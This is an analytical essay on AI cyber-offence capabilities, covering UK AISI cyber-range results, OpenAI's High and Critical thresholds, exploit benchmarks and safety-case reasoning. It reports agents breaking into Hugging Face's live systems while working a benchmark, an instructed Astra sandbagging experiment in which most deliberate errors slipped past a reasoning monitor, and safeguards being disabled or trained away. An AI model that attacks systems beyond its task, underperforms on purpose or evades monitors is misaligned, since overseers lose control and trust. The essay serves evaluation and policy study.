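Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and code. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the developers reward the attempts that work. This makes similar sequences of steps more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm Simon and colleagues used for their small attack-planning agents, is also a standard method for training language models.

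The starting points are very different, though. An agent in a simulator begins by acting at random and learns nearly everything it knows about attacking from rewards for captured machines. A language model can already describe exploits and write one in simple cases before reinforcement learning begins. Its rewards need not involve hacking, because a model that has learned to test its work and recover from mistakes in ordinary programming will probably do the same on a network.

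The two kinds of agent also adapt differently during an attack. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed, and it adapts because each result is added to the text it uses to choose its next command. It can therefore attack an unfamiliar network on its first try, whereas Nguyen's agents first needed many practice attacks.

Read literally, "without an exploit model" also describes language-model agents, because nobody gives them a table of success probabilities. However, their training data partly replace such a table. A model trained on many accounts of a particular exploit may predict fairly well when it works and how it tends to fail. The phrase therefore does not distinguish Schwartz's agents from the most capable systems of 2026.

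### Coping with uncertainty and losing track

Sarraute's planner needed an initial probability for each configuration a machine might have, and an outside attacker has no obvious source for these. A language model's training data contain a great deal about what company networks usually look like and which settings administrators often get wrong. The model can therefore make reasonable guesses about an unfamiliar network without records from an earlier test, although it does not calculate with this information as the planner did, and its guesses may be wrong.

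A language-model agent can also learn more from a failed exploit. In Schwartz's simulator, the agent learned little more than that the exploit had failed. A real program usually prints an error message, which may show that the account lacks permission or that the software is not the expected version. Language models are best at interpreting text, while agents trained in simulators rarely cope with such messages, as *PentestChain* pointed out.

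In the test by Ondřej and colleagues, language-model agents coped best with new addresses, which gives some support to this account. But those agents sometimes repeated themselves, which suggests they had trouble keeping track of what they had already done.

That weakness matters more as attacks get longer. The agent's memory is the record of the attack, and a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. As the attack goes on, the surrounding software has to shorten the record or drop its older parts, so a password found in the second hour may be missing by the tenth. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* reported in 2025 that language-model agents had trouble keeping to a coherent plan over a long attack. It proposed CHECKMATE, in which a classical planner chooses the steps.

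An agent can also keep notes in a file. Good notes may help a language model the way the running record helped Simon and colleagues' small agents, although the systems are very different.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far such agents get in long attacks. It uses cyber ranges, which are emulated networks built for testing or training attackers and defenders. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave results for The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

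Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to finish the attack, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps overall, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, just past the middle of the attack.

Long attacks demand great reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would have to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, because

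0.963³² ≈ 0.30

Raising that figure to 98.4% would double the share of completed attacks to 60%. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can often retry them, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can look like a large gain in ability.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version of the same model finished six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance nearly one time in five. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence of progress. The Decoder describes this range as a simulation of an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office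 part of the network and could not complete the range, but the later version completed it in three of ten attempts.

These ranges had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

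The Last Ones is the language-model test most similar to the attack-planning experiments. As in Nguyen's test, a route was guaranteed to exist, and the agent had to find and follow it. But Nguyen's agents chose from a list and had practised on the same network, while Mythos Preview had to work out each command itself. Its three successes in ten attempts are therefore more impressive than they look beside Nguyen's ten out of ten.

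### Zero Energy

By December 2026 AISI had built a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. Nobody could be sure beforehand that a way in existed, whereas in the simulators used for attack planning, the program that generates the networks often guarantees one.

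Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate sections for the company's general business, administrators and researchers. The network's protections include a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts and software that watches each machine for signs of attack. The models started on a machine that had access to the network but no login details for it. They received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

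AISI tested three OpenAI models: GPT-6 Astra, whose training OpenAI had partly paused in the summer; its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra; and GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model released in July 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Even a perfect score over 12 runs leaves some doubt about the true success rate, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. The gap between the two Astra models and Sol is much less doubtful, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions.

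The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI spent five months building the range, so, as Thesis9 points out, some news reports were comparing the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it when they set those months against the five-hour run. It would be far more useful to know how long a team of human experts would need to break into Zero Energy.

The models' methods surprised AISI more than their speed did. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of communication protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

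An agent with a fixed exploit list can only retry those exploits or give up when all of them fail. In the same situation, the Astra models investigated why the defences worked and where they might not. This is strong evidence that the models can do at least part of what exploit creation requires, and can do it while planning and carrying out an attack.

The result is weaker evidence that the models found previously unknown flaws. The systems on the range had only the security fixes available before September 2026, so they could still have contained flaws that others had since reported and fixed. The models had no internet access to look up recent reports, but some relevant knowledge could have come from their training data.

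### A head start and no defenders

The range's builders made a setup error that let the models reach protected internal systems directly. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards. They still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The 23 successes therefore show that the models could take over a well-protected network from inside, but show much less about their ability to get in from outside, which is the first difficulty for many real intruders. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

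The network also had no security staff and no AI system to investigate alerts and respond, although its machines had automated protection. Even the automated defence that Hassan and colleagues simulated stopped most of their agents unless training introduced the difficulties gradually. The median run took 15.4 hours and probably involved many failed experiments, which would give a competent security team a long time to notice something. However, the models had no reason to avoid detection. An agent told to do so might behave quite differently, and this test cannot show whether it would succeed.

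The range also lacked the Windows protections that isolate stored login secrets from the rest of the system, because they did not work well on nested virtual machines. These protections might have made it harder for the models to collect passwords. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment, so the models had less to explore but also less to exploit. Most companies have all three, and a careless employee or an abandoned server is often easier to attack than anything in Zero Energy.

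The test conditions also limit who could repeat the result. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report from AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, states that the team disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the team tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. Disabling safeguards makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but a member of the public who asked the released version for the same attack should meet refusals and monitoring. The test did not measure how well those work.

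AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human giving directions could produce stronger results, and because the test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models may be capable of more than they did on Zero Energy, but Zero Energy was also easier in several ways than a well-run company's network.

### Results from other evaluators

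GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is especially informative because the model was already good at attacking networks in simpler tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short, separate tasks. Sol succeeded in 94% of simulated network attacks and Astra in 100%, while in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities they scored 85% and 100%. The small gap on the network tasks did not predict the gap on Zero Energy, where Sol never succeeded and Astra succeeded in every completed run.

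One explanation is that the best models no longer differ much in their competence at known kinds of network attack, and that Zero Energy rewarded original research. Another is that Astra is more reliable over tens of hours. Both probably played a part, and the results do not settle which mattered more. In either case, a high score on short network-attack tasks was a poor guide to whether a model could break into a well-protected network.

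Sol scored 51% and Astra 52% on evading detection, so Irregular found hardly any progress in the ability that Zero Energy did not test. Irregular also reported that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems protected by good current security practice throughout. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a network is hardened if it has several modern protections but one important set is switched off and there is an accidental way past its outer defences.

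A test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen provides some evidence about the stage that Zero Energy's setup error let the models skip. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test network on which Claude Mythos, given a stolen employee's login, gained administrator control in every attempt. It also succeeded from outside the network without a login, which none of the other models managed. At least one language model can therefore carry an attack from the outside to full control, though this test does not show how it would do on a better-defended network.

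In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, but adding a cheap piece of software to it undercut that ranking. An evaluator who tests a model with one set of supporting software may badly underestimate what it can do with another.

There is also evidence that language models find flaws nobody had listed in systems that people use. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found several real problems, including one, unknown to the institute's engineers, that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. People directed this search and the models did not have to carry out an attack, so it is evidence only that models can help find flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which shows that such agents can attack systems outside test networks.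 OpenAI says Astra was not involved in that intrusion.

### The response of Britain's cyber agency

The NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some of Britain's company networks, particularly those that fall short of the agency's basic security standards. It also warns against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

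The questions that AISI's caveats leave open are mostly about well-defended networks with alert staff. Many organisations have neither good defences nor anyone monitoring their networks, and for them the results of The Last Ones may be more relevant than those of Zero Energy.

The agency expects the ability to spread. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the most advanced ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so if that lag holds, a comparable open model would appear in the first months of 2027. The NCSC says only that this is likely during 2027. The lag is an average over many abilities and may be longer for this one. Once an open model is released, its developer cannot monitor or withdraw the copies people run on their own computers, and users can train away its refusals.

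The NCSC says any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. It advises organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and retire old equipment they can no longer maintain. The agency says little of this advice is new. Fast patching mostly stops attackers who rely on published exploits, including any agent with a fixed list of them. Against an agent that can find weaknesses itself, organisations depend more on having fewer systems to attack and on detecting the intrusion. The NCSC expects that attacks by current models would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds before the attack is complete.

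## What cyber capability thresholds say and how they are tested

AI developers define cyber capability thresholds mainly by results, such as a working exploit or a completed attack, so evaluators need tests that can stand in for those results. A planner that picks from an exploit list meets some parts of the definitions but not others, and it could not attempt some of the usual tests.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

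OpenAI places a model at the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. OpenAI's two examples are automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which presumably means flaws useful in a real attack.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human intervention. It also reaches that level if, starting from no more than a general goal, it can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI repeated it almost unchanged in September 2026.

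At both levels, a system can qualify either by creating exploits or by carrying out a whole attack. A program that never writes an exploit could therefore still qualify, but only by carrying out whole attacks.

OpenAI's High level addresses the volume of attacks, since automation could multiply the kinds that people already carry out and give attackers an advantage over defenders. The Critical level addresses operations that use new zero-days or new ways of controlling compromised machines, which OpenAI considers the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. An agent that picks from a public exploit list could add to the volume of attacks but would rarely surprise defenders, so High is the more plausible level for it.

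The safeguards required for a High model include tighter security and, before large-scale use inside the company, protection against the model's own misbehaviour. For a Critical model, the 2025 policy was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) restated the High level in plainer terms, and the new definition differs slightly from the original. A High model can now be one that develops working zero-day exploits for remote use against well-defended systems, or one that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The original definition doesn't mention zero-days or stealth, and it requires the model to automate operations rather than just assist with them. Because the restatement is stricter about exploits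 and looser about autonomy, a borderline model could be High under one version but not the other.

OpenAI comes closest to naming attack planning in a separate category called long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI studies this ability but has not set High and Critical levels for it. It is a "research category", meaning that it does not yet meet the criteria for closer tracking.

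### The decision on Astra

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of test results. Although it had not found that Astra had reached the level, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A threshold can therefore affect development before anyone has shown that a model has crossed it.

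OpenAI settled on the Critical level in September. The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly concerns exploit creation. In the most demanding tests, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the test version lacked some of the public release's protections, so they had Astra adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system, and within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

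The classification still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and these tests covered two products. Irregular tested Astra more broadly, on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the successful attacks affected browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

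Astra might not have met the threshold on a strict reading of "hardened", because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's looser reading seems reasonable, since the browser had its normal protections when Astra's adapted attack succeeded.

### Policies at other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, lists twelve developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, that have published policies on severe risks. Such a policy does not necessarily include a threshold for cyberattacks.

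The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, none of which is for hacking. Two are about chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and the last covers the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. None of the earlier changes described in Anthropic's public log (2026), up to May 2026, added a cyber threshold.

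Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold, but the company assesses hacking under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says the framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement, covers cyber offence and rates models' capabilities in tiers. The company says it also limits direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations.

Another developer's framework, which METR (2025) tracked in November 2025, names four main risks: cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four but lets developers define their own risk tiers, so it does not set a common cyber threshold.

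Neither OpenAI's cyber levels nor Anthropic's four thresholds name a training method, such as reinforcement learning, or mention the absence of an outcome model. Under OpenAI's definitions, two programs that can carry out the same attacks count equally, even if one learned by trial and error and the other had a complete table of success probabilities. OpenAI did hold back a large reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, but this was because, as OpenAI explains, it was first raising the safety and security requirements for the training environment, and not because of the method itself.

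### A planner with an exploit list, element by element

OpenAI's definitions combine several requirements, and a planner's performance on one is weak evidence about the others. The table applies these requirements to the kind of planner demonstrated in the experiments. This planner has learned to choose attacks from a fixed list, and it can capture a small, undefended network of real machines after practising on that network.

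| Element | High | Critical | Planner with an exploit list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result achieved | Automated operations from start to finish, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Working zero-day exploits, or complete attacks | Partly meets it: captures machines but skips other stages of an intrusion |
| Hardness of the target | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations | Hardened | Not shown: the test networks had flaws that suited the list |
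| Human help | Automated | None for exploits, and only a general goal for attacks | Meets it during the attack, but people supply the exploits beforehand |
| Novelty of the attack | Not required | Unknown flaws or new strategies | Fails on flaws, though the sequence may be new |
| Added help to an attacker | Removes a bottleneck to larger operations | A new kind of threat | Unproven at High, and unlikely at Critical |

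For whole operations, the requirement that the target be hardened is the most difficult to apply, because the result depends on the exploit list as much as on the planner. Suppose a company usually installs fixes within a week. A planner with last year's exploits would probably fail to get in, but the same planner might succeed with an exploit published that morning. An evaluator who wanted to test planning against a reasonably hardened target would therefore have to specify how recent the exploits could be.

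The human-help requirement depends on when the help arrives. Nobody had to guide Nguyen's agents once an attack began, but other people had written their exploits. OpenAI's experts also helped Astra in advance by providing source code and tools, but they did not provide the flaws or exploits, which were the subject of the test. An exploit list supplies that part of the answer, and it is more than the "high level desired goal" in the definition of a Critical attack.

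A planner can combine known exploits in a sequence nobody has tried before, as Phillips and Swiler pointed out in 1998. OpenAI's examples of novel operations use new zero-days or new methods of controlling captured machines, which suggests that a new sequence of known steps would not count as a novel strategy.

Thresholds based on added help compare a model with what attackers could already do. OpenAI's High level for biological weapons explicitly compares a model's assistance with the tools available in 2021. Its cyber levels give no date, but its general criteria for tracking a risk also give 2021 as an example. By then, Core Security had been using an attack planner commercially for about a decade. To count as added help, learning without an outcome model would have to make attacks cheaper, larger or available to more people than that technology did.

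The strongest argument that a planner meets the High level is that OpenAI introduces its examples with the word "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could presumably count too. If a shortage of people who can plan attacks well is what stops criminals from attacking more networks, cheap planning software would qualify. The experiments have not shown this, because none of them compared how much human attackers could achieve with and without a planner.

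The 2025 wording of the Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented model", so an evaluator should consider a language model together with the software it can use, including a planner. A system such as CHECKMATE, which combines a language model with a classical planner, might reach a level that neither part would reach alone.

### Turning a definition into a test

Evaluators cannot attack many critical real-world systems to see whether a model meets the definition, so they test parts of the ability on software and networks they control. AISI uses narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure specific skills, and cyber ranges to measure whether a model can keep planning and acting throughout a long attack.

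Narrow tasks are easy to repeat and score, but they can quickly become too easy for models. OpenAI reported that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. By the time of Astra, OpenAI had retired both its internal capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess the High level, because they no longer distinguished between strong models.

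Exploit-writing benchmarks are more demanding. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets the source code, the fix for the flaw and standard development tools, but no example of an attack. OpenAI describes 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw. If one of them reaches the final milestone, the model gets full credit for that flaw, so cᵢ = 1. Otherwise the credit is

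cᵢ = (number of different milestones reached in the five attempts) / 16

The benchmark score is the average over all 41 flaws:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₁) / 41

This measures what a model can do at least once in five attempts, which may be much more than it does reliably. If each attempt at a flaw had an independent 30% chance of full success, the model would get full credit for about 83% of the flaws (1 − 0.7⁵).

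Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks prior knowledge may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. Recalling a known attack would be just as useful to a real attacker, but it is poor evidence that Astra could have written an exploit for an unfamiliar flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

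ExploitGym has 869 challenges and a stricter standard for success. The model must take control of a remote target, and an automated judge must confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI's agents were working on this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version that stays offline.

A planner with an exploit list would score zero on both benchmarks because it cannot write code. That score would correctly reflect its inability to create exploits, but would not measure its ability to break into a neglected network. Cyber ranges suit such a planner better, but someone must give it exploits that match the machines, and its success would depend as much on that match as on the planner.

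On Irregular's long-attack challenges, Astra solved nine out of ten at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure matters more if an attacker can easily try again, as criminals often can by moving on to another company. The average is more informative for attacks on a single monitored target, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

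OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in the areas it tracked. Developers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case, which sets out claims about a system's safety and the evidence for them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for a cyber inability argument, which rests on what a model cannot do.

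The basic reasoning is that causing some harm requires a certain ability, and any model with that ability could pass certain tests. Therefore, if a model fails those tests even when evaluators try hard to get its best performance, it lacks the ability and cannot cause the harm.

An inability argument works only if the tests cover every likely route to the harm. If the tests covered only exploit creation, an agent that could only use published exploits would fail them but could still attack companies that had not installed fixes. For such an agent, the argument would need network tests with a realistic exploit list. The evaluator would also have to justify the list, because an outdated one could make a dangerous planner look harmless.

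A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts will still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. If a threshold depends on whether a model can ever do something, evaluators may need many attempts before a score of zero is good evidence that it can't.

Evaluators of language models must also consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably if the model attempted it covertly. The experiment measured what Astra could do when instructed, and is not evidence that it underperformed in its cyber tests. But it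 weakens any future argument that a similar model is safe because it failed such tests.

OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument for Astra's cyber skills because the model passed the relevant tests. OpenAI's case for release depends on safeguards, including refusals, monitoring and restricted access. The inability argument remains useful for weaker models and for abilities Astra has not shown.

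### Computing budget and scores

A model may fail a test because it reached its computing limit before it could finish. Evaluators usually set this limit as a maximum number of tokens, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. Raising the limit can only increase the model's success rate or leave it unchanged. A model that always needs 60 million tokens for an attack would score 0% with a limit of 50 million and 100% with a limit of 70 million.

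In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The two cybersecurity benchmarks were a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. Each model had five attempts per task. Automated feedback showed whether the model had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress.

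Larger budgets substantially improved performance in cybersecurity and several other fields. Newer models usually scored higher when the budget was large, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore increasingly underestimate progress as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

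The evidence for cybersecurity is somewhat less uniform than for the other fields because McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier cyber results, which came from a different set of models and slightly different procedures. They therefore excluded these results from their more detailed comparisons. The general finding still matters for thresholds, because a developer that tests only with a small budget may conclude that a model cannot carry out an attack when an attacker with more money could get it to succeed. Results at the low end of the budget range also show what someone with little money could do.

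Budgets also affect the results of attack-planning agents, though the limit is usually on actions or practice rounds. Schwartz's random agent did well largely because it was allowed 500 actions. A generous limit can therefore let a language model show ability it really has, but it can also let an agent without that ability succeed in a simple simulator. Reporting the number of actions or tokens alongside the success rate makes it easier to tell which has happened.

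### The assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published preliminary findings on 23 July and updated them in August. They did not judge whether the model had crossed a threshold, but they tested exploit creation and a long network attack separately, so their results show how the two abilities can differ.

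| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 made partial progress on exploits but never ran its own code on the target. It did complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. A model can therefore sometimes carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network even if it cannot complete a difficult browser exploit. This supports testing the two abilities separately, because ExploitBench alone would not have shown that Kimi K3 could complete the network attack.

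UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. On their rating scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 20% chance of success to about 71%. Other models' ratings drew on more kinds of test, and Kimi K3's had a wider margin of error. Its rating also leaves out its performance in the network attack, the result most relevant to attack planning.

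A single success in ten attempts also leaves the true success rate uncertain. A model with a true rate of 30% would succeed once or not at all in about 15% of ten-attempt tests. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Kimi K3 might have got further with more. The comparison with the US models is more certain, because the gap in average progress was large. The best two US models had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts.

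OpenAI's definitions do not bind Moonshot, but Kimi K3's complete attack meets two of their requirements. It achieved a result, and it worked without human help once testers had given the model access to the network. The attack does not show that Kimi K3 can succeed against a reasonably hardened target, because its target, The Last Ones, is weakly defended. The exploit results do not support the Critical level either.

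Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks during the tests. The evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards against such attempts for the comparison. The institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, after which anyone could run Kimi K3 with a larger budget, better tools or a ready-made exploit list.

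## Arguments for and against making it a threshold

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for treating the ability to learn attacks without an outcome model as a capability threshold. A case for it can start from Schwartz's reason for using reinforcement learning and OpenAI's reason for having thresholds:

1. Keeping an outcome model up to date takes scarce expertise.
2. An agent that learns by trial and error does not need an outcome model.
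3. Capability thresholds exist to catch AI systems that remove bottlenecks of this kind.
4. Therefore, the ability to learn attacks without an outcome model should count as a threshold.

This argument is a reconstruction that no researcher or company has endorsed. Each premise is partly true but has a weakness.

### Whether outcome models were the bottleneck

Outcome models do take work to maintain. Schwartz points out that an exploit's chance of success can differ widely between Windows and Linux machines.

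However, a company with a good exploit toolkit may already have most of the figures. Hoffmann suggested using Core Security's own statistics on its exploits, saying "the probabilities we need are already there". He thought it was much harder to specify what each target machine runs and what an outside attacker should initially believe about it. Agents that learn to scan unfamiliar networks help with that problem. This is a better argument for reinforcement learning than the one about outcome models, but it depends on how well the agents perform on new networks.

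Human intruders can manage without a formal outcome model because they know from experience roughly what is worth trying. So the premise is more plausible if the bottleneck is expert judgement. But then any software that supplies this judgement removes the bottleneck, including Sarraute's planner, which had an outcome model.

How much is such judgement worth? Suppose an intruder has 20 exploits, exactly one of which works on the target. An intruder who knows which one needs a single attempt. One who tries them in random order needs 10.5 on average. If nobody is watching, both get in. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting a defender, who ends the attack. The intruder who has to guess succeeds with probability

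(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) / 20 ≈ 44%

while the other still always succeeds. On a monitored network, then, good judgement can more than double the success rate. But if none of the 20 exploits works, both intruders fail, however well they choose. The tests of trained planners on real machines had no defenders, so they could not measure the main benefit of choosing well.

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack. They then used incident records and experts' cost estimates to identify the stages that cost attackers the most. The paper names vulnerability research, exploit development and sophisticated social engineering (deceiving people to get access) as stages that have historically limited complex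 attacks to well-resourced groups. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months.

Those examples don't include maintaining outcome models or choosing among known exploits. This is moderately good evidence that exploits were the larger bottleneck, at least for sophisticated attacks. Planning still matters, because Rodriguez and colleagues also worry about AI that increases the speed and scale of attacks, and planning software could do that.

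### Where the expertise goes

The second premise leaves out the simulator's author, who has to write the outcome model that the agent does without. Services in Schwartz's simulator can be just labels, which is convenient for experiments, but for real use Schwartz expected to replace each label with a particular program and version. Someone would then have to keep that list current, which is much the same work that learning was supposed to remove.

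Perhaps one expert could build a good simulator and thousands of people could use the agents trained in it. Those users would need very little expertise, so the effect on attackers could be large. But people can share an outcome model just as easily, as Core Security did with its customers.

The agents that Nguyen trained on virtual machines are an exception, but they needed a copy of the target network instead. This replaces one difficult requirement with another for an intruder, because building the copy takes the information that Hoffmann considered hardest to get.

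Learning without a model will lose any special advantage if language models can draft outcome models reliably, as the *CVE2AP* project hopes.

### Whether removing a bottleneck is enough

OpenAI's High level refers to removing bottlenecks, and other developers use related ideas. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that many safety frameworks cover capabilities or outcomes that could tip the balance towards attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares OpenAI's levels with Google's critical level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

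In these definitions, a bottleneck matters because removing it leads to harm. But removing one may do little harm if another remains, such as when a planner has no exploit that works on the target. The third premise leaves out the condition that no other bottleneck prevents the harm, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out criteria for a capability that should trigger costly safeguards. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and it must be one that might appear fairly soon. Reducing the risk must take difficult measures that need preparation, and it must be possible to design a demanding test for the capability. The potential damage must also be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing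 more than $10 billion.

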